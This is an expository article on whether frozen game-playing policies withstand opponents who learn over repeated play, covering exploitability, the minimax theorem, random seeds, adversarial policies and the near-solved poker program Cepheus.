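# Frozen game-playing policies against opponents who learn over repeated play

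## What it means to freeze a game-playing policy

A game-playing policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. Every program that plays chess, poker or a video game follows one, whether a programmer wrote it or a learning algorithm developed it over millions of practice games. Developers often train and test such a program (an "agent"), then freeze its policy before release, so that people who play it a year later face the same policy as people who played it on the first day. Human opponents can still learn by remembering what worked, trying unusual tactics and telling each other what they find. Whether a frozen policy can withstand such opponents is partly a question for game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and partly one that can be answered from the records of well-known agents whose opponents have had time to look for weaknesses.

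The usual reason for freezing a policy is caution. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce faults that nobody has tested for.

### The basic terms, in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so it is a two-player zero-sum game. A single throw involves only one situation, so a policy (game theorists usually say "strategy") is just three probabilities, one for each move. A poker policy has to cover far more situations. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines a policy over "information states", each of which groups together all the positions a player cannot tell apart, such as those with the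 same visible cards but different hidden cards in the opponent's hand.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) defines a best response as the policy that earns the most against a given fixed policy. The best response to someone who always throws rock is to always throw paper. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) gathers forty-three programs from old programming contests, including one that throws rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Always throwing rock against this program wins 60% of throws and loses 20%, for an average of +0.4. Always throwing scissors averages 0, and always throwing paper averages -0.4. Mixing the three throws gives a weighted average of these results, which can't exceed +0.4, so the best response is to always throw rock.

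A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which nobody gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors both players throw each option a third of the time. The value of the game is the expected payoff that each side can secure with best play, and here it is zero. In symbols, let *u(x, y)* be the first player's expected payoff when she plays *x* and her opponent plays *y*. The value to her is

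*v\** = max over *x* of min over *y* of *u(x, y)*,

the best she can do if the opponent always finds the most damaging reply. Exploitability measures how far a particular policy falls short of that. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it as the value of the game minus the policy's worst-case payoff, *v\** − min over *y* of *u(x, y)*. The scissors-heavy program has an exploitability of 0.4 per throw, always rock has 1, and equal thirds has 0. (Papers differ in their bookkeeping. Timbers and colleagues average the shortfall over both seats at the table, while Lanctot and colleagues count what the opponent wins over a match of 1,000 throws, so that always rock comes out at 1,000.)

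Exploitability is a coarse measure in games that end in a plain win or loss. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that resigns every game. Both are maximally exploitable, but only the first is hard to beat. So it also matters how much work it takes to find an exploit, meaning a way of playing that repeatedly beats a particular agent, whether or not it works against others.

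Exploits can look absurd. Gleave and colleagues studied a game in which one simulated humanoid robot, the runner, tries to get past another, the blocker, and cross a line. The runner and an ordinary blocker had learned by self-play, each training against old versions of the other. A new blocker, trained only to beat this runner, fell to the ground and never stood up. It won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the same blocker.

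### A player who leans slightly toward rock

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock 36% of the time, paper 32% and scissors 32%, and chooses each throw independently of the last. An opponent who always throws paper wins slightly more often than they lose.

The lean is about as large as one measured in human players. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 360 students play 300 rounds each in groups of six, randomly paired each round. They excluded one group whose members hardly changed their throws. The other 354 students averaged 36% rock, 33% paper and 32% scissors (the total is 101% because of rounding), though individuals varied a good deal.

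The students, however, were not frozen. They tended to repeat their previous throw, especially after a win. The frozen player's probabilities stay at 36, 32 and 32 percent, even after fifty losses in a row or a million throws against an opponent who has worked them out.

### Four kinds of agent

Freezing a policy fixes its rule for choosing moves, but the moves can still vary because different situations call for different moves and the rule may involve chance. People loosely use "a trained agent" to mean any of four things.

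| Agent | How it picks a move | What changes between games |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network without search | Directly from the current situation | Nothing |
| Fixed program with search | By calculating ahead from the current situation | Nothing |
| Agent repaired between sessions | Either of the above | Developers retrain or patch it after finding weaknesses |
| Agent that learns from game to game | Partly from what happened in earlier games | The agent updates itself |

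A game-playing neural network uses a large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn a description of the situation into a probability for each move. An agent can act on these probabilities directly, or it can treat them as a first guess and calculate further, which is called search. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built both kinds of agent for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. The agent without search needs only one pass through the network per turn. The agent with search, SearchBot, starts from the same network and typically spends two to twenty minutes per turn looking for a better move.

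An agent that searches during play responds to events within a game, but it need not respond to what happened in earlier games. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) gives a test for this. The tester puts the program in every situation the game allows, one after another, and records the probabilities of its moves in a table. If the table would be the same whatever had happened in earlier matches, the program is "stateless", and the table describes it completely. The search then only computes entries on demand when the full table would be too big to store. The poker program Pluribus searches for a better strategy in the middle of a hand, yet its makers, Brown and Sandholm (2019), call its strategy fixed in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*.

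Memory within a game works the same way, because what the opponent did ten moves ago is part of the current situation. Whether a contest program is frozen depends on what counts as a game. Iocaine Powder, which won the first rock-paper-scissors tournament, kept a set of predictions about its opponent and played whichever counter-strategy had done best so far, so it adapted constantly over a match of 1,000 throws. But Billings, the organiser, wanted each match to start with no memory of previous ones (*RoShamBo Programming Competition*, 1999; "RoShamBo" is another name for the game). Iocaine Powder is therefore frozen from match to match, even though it learns from throw to throw. Someone who found a way to mislead it could try the same trick on the same rule in a later match.

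A program's policy can change even when its code does not. Šustr and colleagues showed this with a toy program called PlayCache. In their game, the first player secretly picks heads or tails. A public coin flip then puts the second player in one of two situations, left or right, and the second player also picks heads or tails. The first player wins if the picks match. The second player is safe as long as the probability of picking heads, averaged over left and right, is one half. PlayCache plays second. It picks heads in whichever situation comes up first and tails in the other, then keeps both choices permanently. A table of its answers would show heads for one situation and tails for the other, which is a perfect equilibrium strategy. But its very first pick is always heads, so an informed opponent is certain to win the first match. No fixed strategy describes the program, because its choices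 depend on stored results from earlier matches. The harm here is small, since the average result approaches the value of the game over many matches. An agent with frozen weights is also not a frozen policy if it keeps notes from one game to the next.

Repairing a policy by retraining it falls somewhere between freezing it and letting it keep learning. Gleave and colleagues retrained their victim policies against the opponents that had beaten them, which protected the policies against those opponents. When they ran the attack again, however, they found a new opponent that beat the retrained policies. Each repaired version is frozen until the next repair, and opponents can study it until then.

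An agent that learns from game to game has no such interval. Brown and Sandholm describe how one such agent could work in principle. It would start with the equilibrium strategy, then shift toward a strategy that exploits the weaknesses the opponent has shown. They add that, except in some restricted methods, this shift makes the agent exploitable too, because the opponent can change strategy at any moment.

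### What opponents have to work with

Freezing an agent's policy fixes the probability of each action it might take in a given situation, so the opponent can estimate those probabilities. The opponent then faces a Markov decision process, a problem with one decision-maker and an environment that follows fixed odds. Timbers and colleagues and Gray and colleagues both test agents by freezing the agent's policy and having an ordinary trial-and-error learning algorithm search for a best response. If the agent were also learning, its probabilities would change while the opponent was still estimating them.

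How well an opponent can find a frozen policy's weaknesses depends on access, and some opponents get only a few games. Gray and colleagues invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in three agents, and together they played 35 games against each. That is enough to spot a blunder that recurs every game, but a few dozen throws against the 36/32/32 player would reveal almost nothing.

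An opponent that can play unlimited games against a frozen policy can find even small or strange weaknesses. The blocker that won by lying down was trained with unlimited games against the runner but no access to the runner's weights. Its training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the runner's.

Replays, the stored records of past games, let people study an agent without playing it, and a community can pool thousands of them. But replays can't show how the agent would respond to something no one has tried against it, such as an unusual opening.

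An opponent with a private copy of a frozen policy can practise against it unobserved, replay one position a thousand times, and develop an exploit before using it in public. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) uses the term "gray-box access" for an attacker who has no direct access to the weights but can, for instance, run a copy of the agent, as anyone can with a commercial or open-source Go program.

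Finally, an opponent may have the agent's weights. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) assumes an adversary who can watch the agent's internal state at every step, which becomes plausible once the agent is open-source. More commonly, the developers have this access and can use it to find flaws before anyone else does.

These levels are not strictly ordered. An opponent may well learn more from a million replays than from ten games of its own. The 36/32/32 player's "weights" are three numbers, and an opponent who reads them learns at once what would otherwise take thousands of throws to establish, but still doesn't know what the next throw will be.

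### Chance and fixed seeds

That last gap in the opponent's knowledge exists only if the throws are really random. A frozen policy can be random. Gleave and colleagues model their victims as following a "fixed stochastic policy", in which the probabilities stay the same and each action is drawn afresh. In rock-paper-scissors, randomness is the only defence because, as Lanctot and colleagues note, an opponent can fully exploit any deterministic policy, meaning one that involves no chance. One of their forty-three programs takes its throws from the digits of pi, so an opponent who recognises the sequence can win every throw.

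Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks patternless. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In the 1980 arcade game *Pac-Man*, the ghosts turn blue and wander when the player eats an energizer, and a random number generator picks their turns. *The Pac-Man Dossier* (Pittman, 2015) explains that the game resets the generator to the same seed at every new level and after every lost life. If a player repeats a route exactly, the blue ghosts therefore repeat theirs. For years, players used this to memorise whole routes, known as patterns.

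The same thing happened before the rock-paper-scissors contest began. Billings announced that Nostradamus, a program by Tim Dierks, had reverse-engineered the random number function used by the tournament software. It scored 100% against the equal-thirds player, whose exploitability is zero in theory. Billings kept the program out of the official event. Much later, Lanctot and colleagues saw a slight version of the problem when equal-thirds play was estimated to lose about 9 points per 1,000 throws to the most successful of their programs. They attributed this partly to noise in the estimates and partly to the deterministic generators.

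So a program that throws 36/32/32 but restarts from the same seed every match has a different policy from the player described above. Its percentages match the player's, but it repeats the same sequence of throws each match, so an opponent who records one match can win every throw of the next.

Predictability is less of a weakness in chess. Because both sides see the whole board and move in turn, a perfect player could be predictable without doing any worse. But if an imperfect chess program is frozen and involves no chance, anyone who beats it once can beat it again with the same moves.

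With true randomness restored, neither the equal-thirds player nor the 36/32/32 player can respond to what an opponent does. Yet nobody can beat the equal-thirds player on average, while always throwing paper beats the other for as long as it keeps playing. Brown and Sandholm observe that in Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, two fast-moving strategy video games, AI agents beat top humans but lost to humans once people had gained experience against them. They suggest this may be because the methods that produced those agents did not guarantee reaching a Nash equilibrium. On that view, the problem was the particular policies the developers froze rather than freezing itself.

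## What an exact equilibrium guarantees against opponents who learn

No opponent can beat the equal-thirds player on average, and a similar guarantee holds in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Each side has a policy that secures at least the value of the game, on average, against every opponent, including one who has studied that policy for years. John von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928) proved this result.

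### The minimax theorem

*John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) reports that von Neumann began by supposing, against the rules of the game, that the opponent already knew the player's choice. The player should then take the choice whose worst possible result is best.

*The Compleat Strategyst* (Williams, 1954), an introduction to game theory written at the RAND Corporation, gives a small example in which Blue and Red each pick 1 or 2, and Red pays Blue the amount in the table.

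| | Red picks 1 | Red picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue picks 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Blue picks 2 | 5 | 4 |

Whichever player has to announce a pick first is worse off. If Blue announces first, her best pick is 2, Red answers with 2, and she gets 4 from Red. If Red announces first, his best pick is 1, Blue answers with 2, and she gets 5.

Von Neumann closed this gap by letting the players commit to probabilities instead of fixed picks. Suppose Blue picks 1 with probability *p*. She then averages 5 − 2*p* if Red picks 1, and 4 + 2*p* if Red picks 2. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at *p* = 1/4, where both are 4.5. Red can keep her average at 4.5, whatever she does, by tossing a coin between his two picks. Either player can therefore announce these probabilities without giving the other an advantage.

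The minimax theorem extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game. With *u(x, y)* again standing for the first player's expected payoff,

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u(x, y)* = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u(x, y)*.

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the opponent replies. On the right, the opponent commits first. Roughgarden (2018) notes in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that replying second can never hurt, because the second player can always do what she would have done going first. By the theorem, replying second never helps either.

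Roughgarden's proof uses linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under constraints that involve only sums and constant multiples. Once the first player has fixed her probabilities, the opponent has a best reply that uses a single move, since mixing moves only averages their results. So the first player chooses probabilities that make a number *v* as large as possible, where her average result against each opposing move must be at least *v*. The opponent chooses probabilities that make a number *w* as small as possible, where the average payment to her for each of her moves must be at most *w*. These two problems are a dual pair, so by a standard theorem the largest *v* equals the smallest *w*. This common number is the value of the game, *v\**.

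Now let *x\** be a policy that reaches the maximum on the left-hand side. In a two-player zero-sum game, these are exactly the policies that can appear in a Nash equilibrium. By the definition of *x\**,

*u(x\*, y)* ≥ *v\** for every *y*.

That inequality is the whole guarantee, and it would hold even without the theorem. The theorem shows that she cannot guarantee herself more than *v\**, even by keeping her policy secret, because the opponent has a policy that holds her to *v\**.

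### Publishing the policy

Because the inequality holds for every *y*, it doesn't matter whether the opponent chose *y* at random, learned it over a thousand games, or worked it out after reading all of *x\**. A developer could publish everything else about a frozen equilibrium policy, including its weights, source code, search routine and the record of every game it has played, and as long as the random draws for the coming game stayed secret, the policy would still get at least the value against the opponent's best reply.

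Williams gave essentially this advice in 1954. Blue can let Red learn all her past actions and her "grand strategy" (Williams's term for her probabilities), as long as she hides each choice until she acts on it. The surest way to hide it is to let a chance device decide, because then even she doesn't know the choice in advance.

An opponent gains nothing from knowing all of an exact equilibrium policy *x\**. Replays, unlimited practice games, a private copy and the weights reveal some or all of *x\**, so none of them helps the opponent.

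A Stackelberg strategy is the best one to commit to when the opponent will see the commitment before replying. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that these strategies coincide with the equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games. So in these games, a developer who expects her equilibrium policy to leak doesn't need to prepare a different one.

### Why poker needs dice and chess does not

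In some games, players don't even need to randomize. Williams describes a couple, Ray and Dotty, choosing a campsite. Ray likes high ground and picks one of four east–west roads. Dotty likes low ground and picks one of four north–south roads. They camp where the two roads cross, at the altitude shown in thousands of feet.

| | Dotty 1 | Dotty 2 | Dotty 3 | Dotty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
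| Ray 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ray 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ray 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Ray's third road guarantees him at least 3,000 feet, and Dotty's second road guarantees her at most 3,000. Since these numbers match, either of them can announce that choice in advance without losing anything.

Chess and Go have the same property. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* shows how to construct an optimal policy by working backwards from finished games. At each position, the player to move picks the move with the best value for them, and that value becomes the value of the position. No step requires a random choice, so being predictable doesn't put a perfect chess player at a disadvantage.

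This changes in versions of chess where the players can't see some of the squares, or where both have to move at the same time. Optimal policies still exist, but they may have to be random. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* adds that the number of actions a player has to randomize between is closely related to how uncertain the players are about the state of the game.

A simplified poker hand shows why hidden cards have this effect. Two players each put one chip into the pot. The first player gets a card that is equally likely to be a winner or a loser, and only she sees it. She can either bet one more chip or show the card. If she bets, the opponent must match the bet or fold and give up the pot.

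She should always bet a winner. If she never bets a loser, an opponent who knows this folds to every bet, and she averages zero. If she always bets a loser, the opponent matches every bet, and she again averages zero. Without randomizing, she can't guarantee more than that. But if she also bets a random third of her losing hands, she averages a third of a chip per hand whether the opponent matches or folds.

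### Many games against the same policy

Von Neumann's theory concerned a single play of a game. Williams reports that some professionals of his day weren't sure they would have arrived at the same theory for a game played exactly eleven times. But if payoffs add up from one game to the next, extending the theory to repeated play takes only a few lines.

Let *X*ₜ be the frozen player's payoff in game *t*. Before that game, the opponent, who has seen all the earlier games and may have read the frozen policy, chooses a policy *y*ₜ by any method. The frozen player randomizes independently in each game, so the expected value of *X*ₜ, given everything that has happened so far, is *u(x\*, y*ₜ*)*, which is at least *v\**. Over *T* games, the expected total is therefore at least *T* times *v\**. Learning affects only the opponent's choice of *y*ₜ, and the bound holds for every choice.

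*Search in Imperfect Information Games* calls a program "sound" if it secures at least the game's value in expectation against any opponent over repeated matches. A frozen exact equilibrium policy is sound. A program that recomputes an equilibrium before each move may not be, even if every computation is correct, because it can start with one equilibrium and continue with another, and the combined strategy may not be an equilibrium.

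In many games one seat is better than the other. The poker hand above is worth +1/3 to the first player and −1/3 to her opponent. Brown and Sandholm therefore write that an equilibrium player will not lose on average provided that the rules favour neither side or the players alternate seats. If two games with the seats swapped are counted as one, the value of the combined game is zero.

Luck can still put an opponent ahead, but there is a limit to how far. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the value is 0. Then the probability that the opponent leads by *c* or more after *T* games is at most

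exp(−*c*² / 2*T*).

For a lead of 100 after 1,000 games, this is exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

The proof tracks the expected value of exp(*λL*), where *L* is the opponent's lead and *λ* is a positive number to be chosen later. In each game the opponent's gain lies between −1 and 1 and, given the past, averages no more than zero. For any such gain *g*, the average of exp(*λg*) is at most (exp(*λ*) + exp(−*λ*))/2, which is at most exp(*λ*²/2). Each game therefore multiplies the expected value of exp(*λL*) by at most exp(*λ*²/2), so after *T* games it is at most exp(*λ*²*T*/2). But if the lead is *c* or more with probability *q*, that expected value is at least *q* × exp(*λc*). So *q* is at most exp(*λ*²*T*/2 − *λc*), and setting *λ* = *c*/*T* gives the bound, known as the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. The same bound applies to the chance that the lead reaches *c* at any point during the *T* games,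 so an opponent can't exceed it by stopping while ahead.

The bound is loose. Against a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a third of throws are ties, and an opponent's actual chance of leading by 100 points after 1,000 throws is under 0.01%.

The bound also indicates how much evidence a lead provides. Always throwing paper against the 36/32/32 player gains an average of 40 points per 1,000 throws. A lead of 40 after 1,000 throws is weak evidence, because the chance of it against a perfect player could be as high as 45%. After 100,000 throws the expected lead is 4,000, and the chance of that against a perfect player is at most exp(−80), effectively zero. Short matches are especially hard to interpret when many people play and only the winners report their results. If 1,000 people each played 1,000 games against a perfect player, up to about seven of them could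 be expected to finish 100 ahead by luck.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. The game has two sides, and one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.
2. The frozen policy is an exact equilibrium policy.
3. The game that people play against it is the game its developers solved.
4. Its random choices are fresh in every game, and opponents cannot see them in advance.
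5. Payoffs add up from game to game, and each side cares only about its expected total.

If all five premises hold, the frozen policy's expected payoff in the next game is at least the value, whatever its opponents have learned. This guarantee does not extend to games with more than two players or partly shared interests. If the policy is only close to equilibrium, its expected payoff can fall below the value by up to its exploitability in every game. The other three premises can fail even in a two-player zero-sum game that the developers have solved exactly.

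Williams distinguishes the real conflict from the "marks on paper" that represent it, and warns that a solution to the representation is useful only as far as the two match. On his campsite map, changing one elevation is enough to break the match. Dotty's second road originally guarantees her a campsite no higher than 3,000 feet. If the point where it crosses Ray's fourth road rises from 2,000 feet to 6,000, Dotty still takes her second road because her policy is frozen. Ray now takes his fourth road, and they camp at 6,000 feet.

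A change in scoring can do the same. If a win with rock starts to count double, the equal-thirds player loses an average of a third of a point per throw to someone who always throws rock. The new equilibrium is to throw paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. A poker bet whose size is not in the program's model also breaks this premise.

The repeated-play argument assumes that the expected payoff, given everything that has happened so far, is still *u(x\*, y*ₜ*)*. This requires random draws that are new each match and hidden from the opponent. If an equal-thirds player restarts from the same seed every match, an opponent with a record of the first match's throws can predict and beat every throw from the second match on, so the player's expected payoff is −1 per throw.

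Changing the seed isn't enough if opponents can guess it. Suppose the program takes its seed from the time of day in whole seconds, which gives 86,400 possible seeds. An opponent with a copy of the program can try them all and rule out those that don't match the throws so far. After fifteen throws, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is less than 1%, and the opponent can predict the program's remaining throws.

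The guarantee also requires each random choice to stay private until both sides have committed. Roughgarden mentions a robot hand, built at the University of Tokyo, that uses a high-speed camera to win every throw of rock-paper-scissors. Even a player who chose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability would lose to it every time.

**Payoffs that add up.** Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option, "pass", which ties with everything. Choosing each of the other three throws at random with equal probability is still an equilibrium policy for a single throw, and its value is still zero. Now suppose the players play matches of 100 throws, and whoever is ahead by any margin at the end takes the whole prize. The frozen player keeps using the same policy. The opponent throws normally until one point ahead, then passes for the rest of the match.

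This opponent wins about 90% of the matches. The guarantee still holds for points, because in the other 10% the opponent never gets ahead and finishes about nine points behind on average, but it doesn't apply to the prize. The developers could have avoided this by treating the whole match as one game, with the current score as part of the situation. A policy for that game would also pass once it was ahead, and it could still be frozen from match to match.

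Limited funds violate the same premise. Williams compares an outcome that is equally likely to win or lose 1 with one that is equally likely to win or lose 1,000. Both average zero, so both appear as 0 in the payoff table. But a player with 500 has good reason to treat them differently, since she might be unable to keep playing after losing 1,000 once.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even when all five premises hold, the guarantee applies only to the average result. The equal-thirds player still loses one throw in three. The average can also be a loss, since Red in Williams's first example plays perfectly and still loses an average of 4.5 a game.

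The policy is also not guaranteed to exploit weak play. Kjeldsen mentions the common criticism that the minimax solution is too defensive because it gives the best a player can do in the worst possible case. Williams calls the theory conservative and notes that assuming a less capable opponent could lead to other rules. For example, playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each earns nothing on average against the scissors-heavy contest program, while always throwing rock would beat it.

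How much this matters in practice depends on the game. Brown and Sandholm write that in games more complex than rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player will win on average if the opponent ever chooses suboptimal actions, and that even working out how to tie may be hard. But *Search in Imperfect Information Games* notes that the optimal policy may not profit from any of the opponent's mistakes, even when the opponent's policy is highly exploitable.

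An equilibrium policy gains only from mistakes that earn the opponent less than the game's value against that particular policy. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no such mistakes, so someone who always throws rock still breaks even against a policy that plays each throw a third of the time. If the game had a fourth throw that lost to the other three, the same policy would win a point every time the opponent used it. Poker allows many of these mistakes, such as folding a hand that cannot lose. But a poker player can also bluff too often in a spot where the equilibrium opponent does equally well by matching the bet or folding, and the frozen policy gains nothing extra from this, however many hands they play.

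## How small the error must be when the equilibrium is approximate

Except in small games, developers rarely have an exact equilibrium policy. They have a policy with some exploitability left in it, and the guarantee weakens by exactly that amount. If a policy *x* has exploitability *ε*, then by definition

*u(x, y)* ≥ *v\** − *ε* for every *y*.

The argument for repeated play still holds when the equilibrium is approximate. Whatever the opponent has learned before a given game, the frozen player's expected payoff in that game is at least *v\** − *ε*, so over *T* games her expected total falls short of *Tv\** by at most *εT*. An opponent who knows a best response can cause this maximum loss by playing it every time, and because the policy is frozen, the expected loss per game does not shrink.

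Many papers instead use an *ε*-equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain more than *ε* by changing alone. If *x* and *y* form such a pair, the exploitability of *x* is at most 2*ε*. A different opponent can push the first player's payoff at most *ε* below *u(x, y)*. The value of the game is at most *ε* above *u(x, y)*, since otherwise the first player could gain more than *ε* by switching to an exact equilibrium policy.

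The limit *εT* applies to the opponent's average total, so a lucky opponent can exceed it. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the value is 0, the chance that the opponent finishes *c* or more above *εT* is at most exp(−*c*² / 2*T*), the same bound as for an exact equilibrium.

### What an opponent gains by learning

Against the 36/32/32 player, an opponent who throws paper with probability *p* and scissors with probability *s* gains an average of 0.04 × (*p* − *s*) per throw. Rock breaks even. A newcomer who is as likely to throw paper as scissors therefore gains nothing on average, and might play for years without noticing a weakness. The weakness is there from the start, but learning raises *p* and moves the opponent from an average result towards the player's worst case. An opponent who always throws paper gains an average of 0.04 per throw, or 400 units over 10,000 throws and 40,000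 over a million.

How long would it take to be sure of the edge? After *n* games, an opponent with an edge of *ε* per game expects to lead by *εn*, while luck typically moves the lead by *σ*√*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single game's result. The lead grows faster than the luck, and it reaches *z* standard deviations when

*n* = (*zσ*/*ε*)².

For one-sided 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645. Always throwing paper wins 36% of throws and loses 32%, so *σ* is about 0.82 and *n* is about 1,150. The bound above gives about 3,700 throws because it allows for any payoffs between −1 and 1. After 1,150 throws, an opponent who really has this edge has only an even chance of passing the test. For a 95% chance, they need four times as many, about 4,600.

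Halving *ε* halves the loss per game but quadruples the number of games it takes to confirm the edge. By the time the scores pass the test, the expected total loss is *εn*, or *z*²*σ*²/*ε*, so a smaller weakness leads to a larger total loss.

All of this is about confirming an exploit that the opponent already has in mind. Finding one can take far fewer games or far more. Someone who reads the 36/32/32 player's three probabilities finds the exploit without playing. The blocker that won by lying down took millions of time steps to train, but it won so often that a dozen games would usually have been enough to confirm the exploit. Searching also makes confirmation harder, because an opponent who tests twenty useless ideas at 95% confidence can expect one to pass by luck and needs fresh games to find out which results were real.

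### Cepheus

The strongest case for a safe frozen policy comes from heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet and the number of raises. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced Cepheus, a program whose policy for this game has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind per hand, and the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. If the big blind is $10, a perfect opponent wins an average of about one cent a hand against Cepheus.

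Its makers used counterfactual regret minimization, in which a program repeatedly plays both sides of the game. Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight. At every decision, the program keeps a running score of how much better each action would have done and shifts toward the actions with the highest scores.

Suppose each player's regret, averaged over all the rounds, is at most *r*. Then no policy can score more than *r* above the first player's actual average when it faces the opponent's average policy. Likewise, no opponent can hold the first player's average policy to more than *r* below that actual average. The first player's best possible score against the opponent's average policy is therefore at most 2*r* above the worst possible score for the first player's own average policy. The value of the game lies between these two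 scores, so the exploitabilities of the two average policies add up to at most 2*r*, and both approach zero as regret does.

The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ if those that differ only by swapping suits are counted as one. A cluster of 200 computers, each with 24 processor cores, ran a faster version of the method for 68.5 days, a total of 900 core-years. With this version, the two sides' latest policies were less exploitable than their average policies, so Bowling and colleagues kept the latest ones.

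They call a game "essentially solved" if a human lifetime of play is not enough to tell the policy from an exact solution with 95% confidence. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and who uses the best response throughout without a single mistake. That makes

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands.

The standard deviation of one hand is about 5 big blinds, so the smallest edge this player could expect to confirm is

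1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds,

or 1.05 mbb/game. Cepheus comes in just below it.

This standard concerns whether the loss can be detected, not how large it is. Over those 61 million hands, the perfect opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds on average, give or take 39,000. The standard also assumes one person is playing. Confirming an edge of 0.986 mbb/game takes about 70 million hands, and a thousand people playing the best response at the same pace could pool their results and reach that number in about a month. A computer could do it sooner. But the people or the computer would first need to know the best response, and would win only about a cent a hand with a $10 blind.

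*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the 2015 paper, describes a website where the public could inspect Cepheus's policy for weaknesses and play against it. Over two years, people using 39,564 usernames played 3.56 million hands, and Cepheus won an average of 170 mbb/game, or about 606,000 big blinds in all. If every visitor had played the best response on every hand, its expected loss would have been about 3,500 big blinds.

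Most visitors left before finishing a single match of 100 hands, so the overall average is a poor measure of how strong players did. Bowling and colleagues therefore took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each one's hands into two sets, one to rank the players and the other to measure their results, so that luck in the ranking hands could not inflate the measured results. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/game. For comparison, professionals commonly aim to win 50 mbb/game from a weaker opponent.

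These results don't test the 0.986 figure, because 3.56 million hands are far too few to detect an edge that small. The evidence for it is a calculation that covers every possible opponent.

### Programs that looked just as strong

Older limit hold'em programs show how far apart the average case and the worst case can be. Bowling and colleagues played several of them against Cepheus and compared the results with each program's exact exploitability. The last column in this table is calculated with the sample-size formula, using a standard deviation of 5 big blinds.

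| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/game) | Loss to a best response (mbb/game) | Hands to confirm the best response's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 | 1,200 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 | 350 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 | 6,000 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 | 49,000 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.986 | 70 million |

Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than Polaris 2008 did, yet it was almost twice as exploitable. Its expected loss over 10,000 hands was 189 big blinds against Cepheus and 4,408 against a best response. A near-perfect opponent is a poor test of a frozen policy because an equilibrium player does not search for its opponent's particular weaknesses.

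Strong human opponents can miss a program's weaknesses too. Polaris narrowly beat professional players in a 2008 match, although a best response would have won 235 mbb/game from it. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) doubted that an opponent who didn't already know a program's complete strategy could win the full amount. The least exploitable program they measured could lose 135 mbb/game. Their doubt is reasonable for a person at a card table, but less reasonable for someone with a private copy of the program. An opponent who found even half of that 135 mbb/game would still win more than a professional hopes to.

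### Why limit hold'em allows an exact figure

To calculate a best response, a program works backwards from the ends of hands. At each of its decisions, it uses the frozen policy and the actions so far to calculate the probability that the frozen player holds each possible pair of cards, then picks the action with the highest average payoff. The usual method visits every state of the game once. Johanson and colleagues count 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states in limit hold'em, so visiting them all would take ten years at three billion states a second.

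They cut this to 76 days of work for one processor, or just over a day for 72 processors. Their program goes through only the bets and shared cards, which both players can see, and at each point handles all possible private hands (up to 1,326) together. When play ends, it sorts these hands by strength instead of comparing every pair. Treating suits as interchangeable makes the game tree 21.5 times smaller, and the remaining work splits into 24,570 pieces that computers can solve separately.

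This calculation doesn't require knowing the value of the game in advance, because one seat's value is minus the other's and the two cancel when the program adds up what a best response wins from each seat. The calculation also gives bounds on the value. Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/game as the dealer against any opponent and loses at most 89.7 as the non-dealer, so the dealer's seat is worth between those two amounts.

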